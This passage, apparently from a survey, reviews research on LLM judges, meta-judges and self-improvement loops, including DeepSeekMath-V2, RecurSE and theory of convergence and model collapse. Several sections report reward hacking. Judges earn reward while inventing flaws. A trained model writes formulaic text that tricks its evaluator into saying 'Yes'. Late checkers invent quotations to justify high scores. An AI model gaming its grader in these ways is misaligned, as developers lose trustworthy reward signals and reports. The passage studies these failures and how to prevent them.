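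Other evidence on the value of several judges is mixed. Silva and colleagues describe an experiment in which a meta-judge either picked the best of several judges' verdicts or combined them into one. The meta-judge was about as susceptible to biases as a single strong judge, though it showed modestly less position bias. Adding a judge designed to be free of a bias had little effect unless the meta-judge could tell which judge that was. The survey's conclusion that stacked judges have limited value is reasonable, but it rests on a comparison of the main results of only four studies of meta-judging.

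### Teaching the meta-judge with human labels

The clearest success from adding a second level of judging relied on experts. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find faults in mathematical proofs and score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the reward depended only on how close the score was to an expert's, so the model could earn full reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly while describing a flaw that didn't exist.

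To close this loophole, mathematicians rated how accurate and well justified the judge's analyses were, and the researchers trained a meta-judge on those ratings. They multiplied the judge's reward for its score by the meta-judge's rating of its analysis. A judge that scores a proof correctly but gets a rating of 0.5 for its analysis earns only half the reward, and one that invents its reasons can earn nothing.

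Adding the second level raised the average rating of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 but did not change the accuracy of the proof scores. The meta-judge that measured this improvement had also supplied the reward, so a fresh set of expert ratings would have been more convincing.

The meta-judge also helped to label new proofs. The model analysed each proof many times, and whenever an analysis reported a fault, several meta-judgments checked whether the fault was real. If a majority vote confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no reported fault was confirmed, it received a 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were dropped. Repeated analyses catch errors that a single analysis might miss, which leaves the meta-judge to filter out false alarms, an easier task for it than finding missed errors. The procedure replaced human labelling entirely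 in the last two training rounds, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for judges that compare two answers. A model trained on critiques written by people scores the judge's critique. The judge's reward is 1 plus a bonus based on that score if it picked the right answer, and 0 if it didn't, however well it argued. In *Meta-Rewarding*, a persuasive judgment could win even if its score was wrong, because the loop had no correct score to compare it with.

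### Rewarding answers through general questions

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a simpler loop. An evaluator judges each answer using general questions such as "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes". The paper calls these "meta-questions", but the evaluation is at level one because nothing judges the evaluator's judgments.

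When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on GSM8K using its own evaluations of its solutions, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. Some of that rise was probably formatting, since the scoring required the final answer in a box, but the model's accuracy still closely followed that of a model trained on the correct answers. Whether the evaluator changed with the model or stayed frozen at its starting point made little difference.

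When the researchers kept training, the reward continued to rise but accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to write text that made the evaluator output "Yes". Its solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer and presenting it as the only logical conclusion. Stopping early avoids the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires some correct labels.

Averaging the rewards from four evaluators made training smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the model found patterns that most of them scored highly. This suggests that adding more judges of any kind may not help, at least when they all overrate confident prose.

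Providing a few correct answers worked much better. When the evaluator was given the true answer for 10% of the training questions, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts think that these examples anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. The logarithm may also help, by letting one question with a known answer outweigh dozens without. An evaluator that has the true answer might give "Yes" a probability of 0.01% for a wrong one, for a reward of −9.2, while flattering phrases that raise the probability from 90% to 99% gain only about 0.1. The experiment covers one small model on grade-school mathematics, so 1% may not be enough elsewhere.

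## Training the judge and its checker together

In *Meta-Rewarding*, the meta-judge's biases grew so quickly that judge training ended after two rounds. RecurSE (Liu et al., August 2026) also has a model score its own judgments, but it uses a different form of score and relies on a small set of human-verified labels to choose which version of the judge to keep.

### How RecurSE works

The judge grades an answer against a list of rules. It reasons about each rule and gives a verdict of YES or NO. For the rusty-pan answer, rule 1 might require instructions for removing the rust, and rule 2 might forbid irrelevant material. The judge should give a YES for rule 1, but a NO for rule 2 because the answer includes a history of cast iron.

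A checker, which is a copy of the judge, then scores the judgment, and this score is the judge's only reward. Each training step has four parts:

1. The judge writes eight judgments of each answer in a batch of 32.
2. The checker reads the question, the answer, the rules and one judgment, and scores the judgment from 0 to 4. A 4 means that every verdict is right and the reasoning is clear. A 2 means that about half the verdicts are right.
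3. GRPO compares the eight scores for each answer and makes the judgments with above-average scores more likely.
4. The loop copies the judge's new weights to the checker.

Suppose four judgments of the pan answer give NO for rule 2 and get a 4 from the checker, while the other four give YES and get a 2. The average score is 3, so training makes the judge more likely to answer NO. This calculation doesn't use correct labels, so the judge improves only if the checker ranks the judgments correctly.

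The checker gets no separate training. Liu and colleagues expect it to improve along with the judge, because both check a text against rules.

The loop discards a judgment if any rule lacks a readable verdict. It also discards judgments containing the marker that surrounds the checker's score, because otherwise the judge could learn to give itself a score of 4.

The chosen version of the 9-billion-parameter model had trained for 130 of these steps, or 4,160 prompts, fewer than the 5,000 in one round of *Meta-Rewarding*.

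### Why the checker uses a different answer format

In an alternative design, the checker also answered YES or NO, in its case to whether the judge's verdict on each rule was correct. The reward was the share of YES answers. The table compares the two designs on the 9B model between steps 10 and 100, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Checker's output | Reward | Judge's verdicts that were YES | Judge's accuracy |
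|---|---|---|---|
| YES or NO for each rule | 0.465 → 0.698 | 73.0% → 79.1% | 72.9% → 73.0% |
| One score from 0 to 4 | 0.484 → 0.656 | 70.7% → 69.5% | 72.4% → 78.7% |

The reward rose in both designs but rose more in the one where the judge learned nothing, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have picked the wrong design.

Liu and colleagues explain the failure with a simple model of the checker's score:

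score = *a* × quality of the reasoning + *b* × tendency to say YES + noise

The judge and checker share weights, so an update that makes the judge say YES more often can do the same to the checker. When the checker's YES answers are the reward, the reward rises even if the reasoning is no better. A bias toward YES has a less direct effect on a number from 0 to 4, so *b* should be smaller, though the researchers don't claim that it is zero.

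This explanation is incomplete because GRPO subtracts the average score. If the checker raised its scores equally for all eight judgments of an answer, training would not change. For the shortcut to affect the judge, the checker must also score judgments with more YES verdicts higher than other judgments of the same answer.

Besides replacing YES and NO with a number, the experiment had the checker give one overall score and consider how clear the reasoning was, and either change could have helped. A checker that gave a separate number for each rule would show how much of the benefit came from the numeric format.

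### Results for three models

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen models and one Gemma model. The "hard rules" test has 100 prompts and about 250 difficult rules, with labels that people verified. The "all rules" test uses the same prompts with their complete lists of rules, but a panel of models supplied the labels. The other four tests are existing benchmarks:

- HealthBench compares verdicts on medical answers with those of doctors.
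- RubricBench tests whether the judge picks the preferred answer from a pair.
- CheckEval measures the correlation between the judge's verdicts on summaries and human ratings.
- ProfBench covers professional tasks with about 29 rules each.

All figures are percentages except the CheckEval correlations. "Chosen" is the version the researchers' stopping rule selected, and "last" is the version at the end of training.

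| Model | Version | Hard rules | All rules | HealthBench | RubricBench | CheckEval | ProfBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Start | 60.8 | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 0.422 | 73.1 |
| | Chosen | 73.7 | 95.3 | 85.9 | 79.1 | 0.441 | 74.7 |
| | Last | 75.9 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 77.8 | 0.345 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Start | 73.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 0.521 | 74.9 |
| | Chosen | 77.0 | 96.0 | 86.6 | 80.6 | 0.548 | 76.4 |
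| | Last | 75.6 | 95.3 | 86.5 | 81.9 | 0.548 | 75.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Start | 55.9 | 92.5 | 82.8 | 74.9 | 0.442 | 73.1 |
| | Chosen | 61.1 | 92.3 | 86.5 | 76.6 | 0.466 | 74.0 |
| | Last | 59.6 | 92.5 | 85.6 | 76.7 | 0.463 | 73.2 |

The chosen versions improved on the starting models almost everywhere. The 9B model gained the most and roughly matched the untrained 27B model, except on CheckEval. Accuracy on hard rules is lower here than in the comparison of formats, even though both use the same test set, so the two tables are not directly comparable.

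Training the 9B model for longer made it a worse judge overall. Its accuracy on hard rules kept rising, from 73.7% to 75.9%, but its accuracy on all rules fell from 95.3% to 89.7% and its CheckEval correlation fell from 0.441 to 0.345, both below their starting values. The "hard" and "all" tests used the same prompts, so the judge probably got worse at rules it used to handle well, although different label sources may explain some of the drop. The other two models declined much less, and the 27B model's RubricBench score was still rising at the end.

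The 27B model gained only 3.9 points on hard rules, or about ten rules. Its higher starting score left less room to improve, but this does not fully explain the difference. The 9B model eliminated about 33% of its errors on hard rules, the 27B model 14%, and Gemma 12%, even though Gemma started with the most errors. The 27B model also trained on 3,600 prompts instead of 6,400, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. These results can't show whether larger judges benefit less, because they cover only three models, trained in different ways.

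Liu and colleagues also tested whether a better judge leads to better answers. They used the chosen 9B judge to label preference pairs and trained a 27B model on them with DPO. The 27B model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 80.87% to 81.46%. When the untrained judge supplied the labels, the score fell to 79.02%. Training on the trained judge's labels also raised scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points on two tests of following guidelines and procedures.

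### Choosing when to stop

The researchers selected versions with an index that combines the judge's accuracy with the checker's error. Let *A* be the share of the judge's verdicts that are right. The true score of a judgment is 4 times the share of its verdicts that are right, and *e* is the average difference between the checker's score and the true score, divided by 4. The index is:

*V* = (*A* + 2(1 − *e*)) / 3

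The checker's error counts twice because GRPO relies on the difference between two scores. If the checker scores one judgment a point too high and another a point too low, the difference is off by two points.

If the judge's accuracy rises from 0.74 to 0.76 while the checker's error rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the index falls from (0.74 + 1.50)/3 = 0.747 to (0.76 + 1.40)/3 = 0.720. The earlier version therefore has the higher index, even though the later judge is more accurate on the hard rules.

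Something similar happened to the 9B model. On the 0-to-4 scale, the checker's average error fell from 1.64 points to 1.03 by step 130 and then rose to 1.32. The index peaked at 0.742 and ended at about 0.70. On HealthBench, which is not part of the index, both the judge and the checker also did best near step 130.

To see whether the index was necessary, the researchers compared it with simply selecting the version that was most accurate on the hard rules. For the 9B model, accuracy alone would have selected step 180, when the judge beat its starting scores on only two of the four benchmarks. The index selected step 130, when the judge beat them on all four. For Gemma, both methods selected step 160.

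The index is also imprecise. Its 95% interval at step 130 runs from 0.685 to 0.797, which includes the final value of about 0.70. The interval somewhat overstates the uncertainty in comparing versions, because they were tested on the same prompts. When the researchers left out a different third of the prompts each time, the index still selected step 130 or 140.

A more basic problem is that *e* does not measure whether the checker ranks judgments correctly. Suppose two judgments have true scores of 4 and 2. One checker scores them 3 and 1, and another scores both of them 3. Both checkers are wrong by one point each time, so *e* is 0.25 for both. But the first gets the difference between the judgments right, so training goes in the right direction, while the second gives the judge nothing to learn from. The share of pairs that the checker ranks correctly would be a more direct measure.

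One of the paper's own comparisons raises the same doubt. The researchers also tried selecting the version whose checker scores correlated best with the true scores, which for the 9B model was the last version. The checker's scores may therefore have become too high in general while still tracking quality, in which case the growing error would not explain why the judge got worse. But the correlation may mostly reflect differences between prompts, whereas GRPO needs differences between judgments of the same answer. Liu and colleagues did find that late checkers gave mediocre judgments 3s and 4s, which left smaller differences to learn from, and sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score. The index identified a useful version of the 9B model, but it is less clear that it did so for the reason given.

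RecurSE does not use human labels in its reward, but it still needs them to choose which version to keep. They also showed that the YES-or-NO checker was failing. Verifying 100 prompts is much less work than labelling the whole training set, and without this check a developer might well have kept the last version.

### Whether the checker should be a copy of the judge

Liu and colleagues tried several other ways of training the 9B judge. Where the table gives two numbers, the first is from the version they selected and the second is from the end of training.

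| Training method | Hard rules | RubricBench | CheckEval | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.8 | 76.0 | 0.422 | 82.5 |
| RecurSE | 73.7 / 75.9 | 79.1 / 77.8 | 0.441 / 0.345 | 85.9 / 82.9 |
| Frozen copy as checker | 62.7 / 61.3 | 76.5 / 77.8 | 0.442 / 0.454 | 85.0 / 76.0 |
| Untrained 27B model as checker | 73.1 / 72.4 | 79.9 / 79.4 | 0.471 / 0.459 | 79.8 / 79.7 |
| Reward for agreeing with the majority of its own judgments | 65.3 / 56.5 | 73.1 / 73.0 | 0.447 / 0.435 | 82.5 / 83.5 |
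| Imitating 17,000 judgments by other models | 70.2 | 77.1 | 0.394 | 83.5 |

Updating the checker seems to matter for the hard rules, where a frozen copy produced only a small gain. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between frozen and updated evaluators, but they trained a model to answer grade-school math questions.

The case against an outside checker is weaker. Liu and colleagues conclude that a larger fixed model cannot replace a checker that develops with the judge. But the judge trained with the fixed 27B checker did better than the one whose checker developed with it on RubricBench and CheckEval, nearly as well on the hard rules, and worse on HealthBench, where it fell below its starting score. It also changed little between the selected version and the last one. A developer who already has a larger model might reasonably prefer to use it as the checker, especially if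 they have no labels to show when to stop training.

These comparisons also can't show that the checker became a better teacher during training. Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test, which improves two copies of the same system, one with the earlier procedure and one with the later one, using equal resources. For RecurSE, this would mean training the original judge once with the step-0 checker and once with the step-130 checker, keeping both checkers frozen. None of the alternatives in the table does this. Of 26 studies in the audit that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four made such a comparison.

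### Putting human labels in the reward

*DeepSeekMath-V2*, published in November 2025, uses human labels much earlier in the process, because experts' scores and ratings trained both its judge and its meta-judge. A model attempted proofs for 17,503 contest problems that Shao and colleagues had collected, and the experts scored a random sample of those proofs.

If the judge's output is in the right format, its reward is:

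reward = (1 − |judge's score − expert's score|) × meta-judge's rating

Suppose a proof deserves a 0 because step 4 divides by zero. The table shows the rewards for three possible analyses.

| Judge's analysis | Judge's score | Reward for the score | Meta-judge's rating | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the division by zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a flaw in step 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
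| Reports no flaws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rating in the last row follows from the meta-judge's instructions, though it may look like a mistake. The meta-judge checks only the flaws that an analysis reports, so it must accept an analysis that reports none, even if the proof contains obvious errors. The expert's score penalises the missed flaw. In RecurSE, the checker has to catch both invented and missed flaws without labels. *DeepSeekMath-V2* gives the meta-judge a much easier task, which may be why its training held up better.

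*R-Align* (2026) uses a similar reward for judges that compare two answers. The judge earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and a meta-judge approves its reasoning, and 0 otherwise.

Later training rounds of *DeepSeekMath-V2* used repeated analysis instead of experts to label new proofs. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a real flaw, the chance that at least one of 16 independent analyses finds it is 97%. But repetition also makes false alarms more likely. If each analysis of a sound proof has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 16 analyses is 81%. A meta-judge that wrongly confirms only 5% of false alarms would reduce the chance of mislabelling the sound proof to about 8%.

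Repeating the analysis will not reveal a flaw that the judge never detects. The procedure will label the proof as correct, and the next judge will learn from that label. Shao and colleagues checked the automatic labels against expert judgment but did not report an agreement rate.

The researchers also trained the model that writes the proofs to judge its own work. At first, it tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws, so the researchers based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on its evaluation of the proof. Suppose the judge gives a proof 0.5. If the model also scores it 0.5 and describes the flaw accurately, its reward is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.62. If it gives the proof a perfect score, its reward is at most 0.50.

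For the hardest problems, the final model began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results are strong evidence that the whole system works, because human experts graded the proofs. They don't show how much the meta-judge contributed, since the system also had expert labels and a lot of computing time.

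### A partial replication with proofs

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), at a different laboratory, tested whether it helps to reward a judge's analysis as well as its score. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge university-level proofs. They gave their meta-judge an expert's analysis of each proof, so it only had to compare the judge's analysis with the expert's. Its comparisons agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

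The researchers tested the judge on 94 proofs kept out of its training data. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages in the table.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and the analysis | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
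| Same reward, more expert labels | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Valid proofs added to the training data | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Eight checks per proof | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Rewarding the analysis increased the share of flawed proofs that the judge rejected by 4.8 points. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a similar reward did not change the accuracy of the scores. The 4.8-point gain is fewer than five proofs, so the two results may not conflict. Adding valid proofs to the training data had a much larger effect, because the expert-labelled examples were mostly flawed and had made the judge too strict. In the last row, the judge accepts a proof only if all eight checks find it correct, and this repeated checking again helped catch flaws.

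The benchmark also shows how often judges reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. Across all 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the flawed ones, but only 55.1% if a rejection counts only when its analysis is sound. A reward based only on the verdict would count many poorly justified rejections as successes.

All the evidence on RecurSE itself comes from the team that developed it. The runs on Gemma and the 27B model are useful checks, but a replication by another team would be more convincing, especially if it repeated the same training run several times.

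### Other systems that train their own graders

At least one major developer has described using a related method in a released model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the usual separate reward model with the model under training, which grades its own responses against rubrics on tasks that a program can't easily check. Reinforcement learning also trains the model as a grader. According to the report, this needs only a small set of human annotations and makes the scoring highly robust. Its description of the grader doesn't specify what reward the grader receives or include accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how well the grader works.

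Smaller systems differ in what they reward the evaluator for. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026), one model both writes research reports and evaluates them. The evaluator gets a higher reward for choosing rubrics that lead to consistent reports on the same question. This could make training more stable, but reports can be consistent because they all repeat the same mistake.

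*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) tested a nearly opposite reward, which favoured rubrics that gave different scores to different attempts at a task. Such rubrics give reinforcement learning more differences in score to learn from, but they can separate attempts on irrelevant grounds, which could mislead training in the paper's experiments. Rewarding the 4-billion-parameter model for rubrics that matched verified outcomes worked better. Its average success rate on a set of crafting tasks rose from 72.26% to 74.84%, compared with 73.10% when Kimi, a much larger model, wrote and applied the rubrics without this training. The gain is modest, and it required an outside signal about which attempts had succeeded.

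## Where a loop levels off and what moves the limit

Most loops that train a model on its own judgments improve quickly and then level off, including some that also train the judge. The mathematics of repeated procedures explains why the gains shrink, but gives no reason to expect the loop to stop at the right answer.

A loop applies one procedure again and again, so its state after a round, *x′*, is a function *F* of its state before the round:

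*x′* = *F*(*x*)

A fixed point is a value that *F* leaves unchanged. If *F* always shrinks the distance between any two values by at least some constant factor, it is a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same fixed point from any starting value. For example, a judge's average score for a set of essays might move halfway towards 80 in every round. From 60 it goes to 70, 75 and 77.5, and from 100 it goes to 90, 85 and 82.5. Each change is half the size of the one before. If the essays deserve an average of 90, the loop still ends at 80, and a judge that starts at 90 gets worse.

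The formula for repeated review behaves the same way, with *h*/(*h* + *f*) as its fixed point. Shrinking gains are a sign that a loop is converging, but it may not be converging on the truth. To predict where the loop will level off, a developer has to know what determines *F*.

### When the solver and the judge both improve

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposed equations for a loop in which one model answers and judges. The model writes several responses to each prompt and scores them. The loop discards the low-scoring responses and trains the model on the remaining response with the highest length-adjusted probability under the model.

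The equations use uncertainty as the measure of ability. The uncertainty of a response is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so lower is better. *U_s* is the average uncertainty of the model's ordinary responses, and *U_v* is the average for the responses that the loop picks. The gap *G* is *U_s* − *U_v*. Sun and colleagues assume that the gap drives both kinds of improvement:

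change in *U_s* per epoch = −α(*kG* − *b*)

change in *U_v* per epoch = −β(*kG* − *b*)

An epoch is one pass through the training prompts. The constants α and β set how fast the solver and the judge improve, *k* sets how strongly the gap drives them, and *b* allows the loop to stall while some gap remains. With *k* = 1 and *b* = 0, subtracting one equation from the other gives a gap that shrinks exponentially from its starting value *G₀*:

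*G* after *t* epochs = *G₀* × e^(−(α − β)*t*)

Whenever the gap closes by α − β, the solver improves by α. Over the whole run, the solver therefore improves by α/(α − β) times the starting gap:

limit of *U_s* = starting *U_s* − α*G₀*/(α − β)

The table shows the results if *U_s* starts at 1.0, *U_v* starts at 0.8 and α is 0.5.

| β | *U_s* after 3 epochs | Limit of *U_s* | Time for the gap to halve |
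|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the judge never improves) | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.4 epochs |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.667 | 2.3 epochs |
| 0.4 | 0.74 | 0 | 6.9 epochs |

The solver can only catch up with the judge's starting level unless the judge improves too. An improving judge stays ahead for longer, so the solver plateaus later and at a better level. This fits the RecurSE experiments, where a judge gained much less on hard rules when its checker was a frozen copy. The three cases look similar after three epochs, so a short experiment could miss a large difference in the eventual limit.

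There are good reasons not to rely on these limits. Sun and colleagues call their approach phenomenological, meaning they chose equations to describe the observed behaviour instead of deriving them from how training works. They fitted exponential curves to ten epochs of training for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The curves explained over 90% of the variation, but an exponential curve with an adjustable start, speed and limit will fit almost any smooth decline that flattens out.

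Some of the predictions are also implausible. With β at 0.45, the limit is −1.0, which is impossible because no response can have a probability above 100%. With β at 0.2, the limit improves from 0.667 to 0.6 if the solver starts out worse, at 1.1, while the judge still starts at 0.8.

The plateau follows from the assumption that α is larger than β. If the two were equal, the gap would never close and both abilities would improve at a constant speed forever. The equations therefore can't show whether a judge could keep pace with the solver.

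A model can have low uncertainty and still be wrong, since a *U_s* of 0 means only that it gives the same response to a prompt every time. Because the loop picks high-probability responses, *U_v* would usually be lower than *U_s* even if the judge's scores were random. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy rose as uncertainty fell, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.99 for every combination of model and dataset except Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, at about +0.17. But two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate strongly anyway, so the strong correlations are less reassuring than they look.

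Their comparison of three versions of a 1-billion-parameter model is more useful. The fitted value of α was 146.3 for a version with only basic fine-tuning, but 16.0 for one that also had extra mathematics training and reinforcement learning. Models that have already had this kind of training seem to have less to gain, which agrees with the small gains from self-judging that Lu and colleagues measured for reasoning models.

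### Making likely responses likelier

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) describe self-training as sharpening, which means shifting a model's probability towards the responses it rates highest. The rating can be a judge's score or the probability the model assigns to the whole response.

A model can improve by favouring responses to which it already assigns high probability, because it writes one word at a time and can miss its most likely response. Suppose a model begins with opening A 60% of the time and then chooses equally among three endings, so each complete response has a probability of 20%. It begins with opening B the other 40% of the time and then continues in the same way 90% of the time, which gives that response a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely word at each step leads to opening A and misses the most likely response. Calculating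 the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known efficient method always works.

A practical substitute is to sample many responses and keep the most probable one. Huang and colleagues tried this with seven models on six tasks, using 50 samples, and it often did better than choosing the most likely word at each step. Training the model on the selected responses then avoids having to sample so many each time.

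Their formula for reinforcement learning also shows how sharpening levels off. When the reward is probability and the reward's strength is set to one particular value, a round of training squares the probability of each response and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The table shows this calculation repeated, with each round starting from the previous round's model.

| Round | Response A | Response B | Response C |
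|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

The loop converges whether A or B is correct, and only the starting probabilities determine where. If A is correct, accuracy almost doubles in three rounds and then cannot rise further, but if B is correct, accuracy falls from 30% to under 2%.

Whether sharpening helps therefore depends on whether the model's ratings track quality. Huang and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-mini's correct answers on MATH were noticeably more probable than its wrong ones. Sun and colleagues, using the same model and benchmark, found no useful link between uncertainty and accuracy during training. The first study compared answers from a single model, while the second followed a model as it changed. Together they suggest that a rating can be informative at the start of training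 without being a safe target for it.

The model must also produce good responses often enough for the loop to find them, a condition that Huang and colleagues call coverage. If one response in 1,000 is good, a loop that samples eight has a 0.8% chance of seeing a good one, and a loop that samples 50 has about a 5% chance. Huang and colleagues prove that training on the best samples works when coverage is sufficient, and that reinforcement learning can work without it by deliberately exploring unusual responses. The model must still rate responses well, though, because exploration searches for whatever the model rates highly.

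### What a closed loop cannot learn

According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information about the data's source. A closed loop, which receives no outside signal, therefore adds no facts about the world, however many rounds or levels it has. For example, if nothing in a model's training data reveals when a particular village bridge opened, the model can't discover the year by guessing and then judging its guesses.

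However, the theorem ignores the effort of computing. The number 8,051 fully determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so factoring it adds no information in the theorem's sense, but the calculation still helps someone who needs the factors. Huang and colleagues therefore treat self-improvement as a computational problem, in which the model extracts knowledge that it has but cannot easily use.

This helps explain why Song and colleagues found a useful gap on arithmetic but almost none on trivia. It also shows why the information argument is of little use for finding the limit in mathematics. Every theorem already follows from the axioms, so a model that knows the axioms could in principle learn an enormous amount without new information. In practice, the limits of its judge and its coverage will stop it much sooner.

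### Retraining on output that a verifier accepts

"Model collapse" is the decline that can follow when models train on generated data. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested whether filtering the data prevents it. A model trained on unfiltered solutions to arithmetic tasks did worse than the model that generated them, even with 10 million samples, 50 times the generator's original training data. When a perfect verifier selected the samples, accuracy nearly doubled. An imperfect verifier was enough for the new model to overtake the generator, at about 0.6 on a scale from 0.5 (random selection) to 1 (a perfect verifier).

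Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed what happens when the process repeats in linear regression, where a model estimates how strongly some quantities depend on others. The model starts with an estimate from real data, generates synthetic data from that estimate, and re-estimates using only the data that a verifier accepts. The verifier accepts data points that are close enough to the predictions of its own estimate, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge center.

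Filtering removes erratic data, which makes the new estimate less noisy, but it also pulls the estimate towards the verifier's. One round helps if the reduction in noise outweighs the added bias. Yi and colleagues prove that, over many rounds, the process is a contraction, so the model's estimate converges to the verifier's, provided that the number of accepted samples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit. If the verifier is unbiased, the model converges to the truth, but this takes several rounds even with unlimited synthetic data.

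A biased verifier can produce gains that later reverse. Suppose the true value is 2.0, the verifier's estimate is 2.2, and each round moves the model's estimate halfway to the verifier's.

| Round | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 2.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 2.16 | 0.16 |
| Limit | 2.20 | 0.20 |

The model passes close to the truth in round two on its way to the verifier's estimate. A developer who stopped there would have an excellent model but would need an outside measurement to know it. A model that started at 2.1 would only get worse.

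The researchers saw similar patterns in real models. They trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. On a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the best version scored 21.17, not far behind the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. But the verifier had been trained on those 60,000 images, so its choices gave the generator indirect access to them. When the verifier was trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving sooner or even got worse.

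A loop can level off even without a biased verifier. In another experiment, a language model with 135 million parameters wrote news summaries, and the loop kept those that shared the most words with the reference summaries. Performance rose and then levelled off within 15 rounds, even though the verifier had the references. The proof assumes that the model can represent the truth exactly, which a small language model probably can't do. The model also learns only from summaries it can already write.

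The theory covers a fixed verifier outside the model. When a model judges itself, retraining also changes the judge, so the training target changes each round. If the judge becomes more like the solver, their outputs could match without being any more accurate.

### Two methods that go further

Boosting is an older machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. In AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed in the 1990s, each round trains a simple classifier, checks its predictions against the correct labels, and gives more weight to the examples it got wrong. The next classifier then concentrates on those examples, and the final prediction is a weighted vote. If every classifier is right on at least a share ½ + γ of the weighted examples, then after *T* rounds:

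training error ≤ e^(−2γ²*T*)

Classifiers that are right 60% of the time have a γ of 0.1. The bound is 13.5% after 100 rounds and 0.09% after 350, which means no errors on a training set of 1,000 examples. Here too the gains shrink each round, but the error approaches zero because every round uses the true labels. If the combined classifier's own predictions served as the labels, no prediction would count as a mistake and there would be nothing to reweight. The guarantee covers only the training examples, and it fails if the later classifiers can't beat chance on the hard cases that remain.

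AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, comes closer to a model that judges itself. It learned by playing against itself, without human games. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses the network to look several moves ahead. The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests, so DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search. This difference in move quality is another form of the generation-verification gap, and AlphaZero used it to surpass the strongest existing programs.

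AlphaZero's training corrects its estimates of who is winning towards the results of finished games, which the rules decide. This stops it from indefinitely rewarding positions that merely look good, an error that could otherwise easily have repeated in every round. The information argument doesn't rule out this improvement, because the rules fully determine the best move. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the player, so the task stays difficult. A loop that judges advice on cast-iron pans has no rules to decide whether the advice worked.

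### Adding outside data, early or late

Sun and colleagues tested how much a limited amount of outside data raises the plateau. For some prompts, they replaced the response the model picked with one from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. They introduced all these responses in the first epoch, spread them evenly over the run, or held them back until the eighth epoch. The table gives accuracy on the training questions.

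| Training | Phi-4-mini, MATH | Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.31% | 73.42% | 36.02% | 63.10% |
| Own responses only | 45.08% | 88.53% | 49.16% | 88.66% |
| Outside data in epoch 1 | 46.33% | 88.54% | 53.48% | 88.26% |
| Outside data spread evenly | 46.56% | 88.44% | 52.74% | 88.23% |
| Outside data in epoch 8 | 45.83% | 88.90% | 51.31% | 87.19% |

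Outside data helped on MATH, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.47%, well above what the small models reached alone. It made little difference on GSM8K, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 91.18% and the small models were already close to 89%. An outside source seems to raise the limit only if it is clearly better than what the loop would reach without it.

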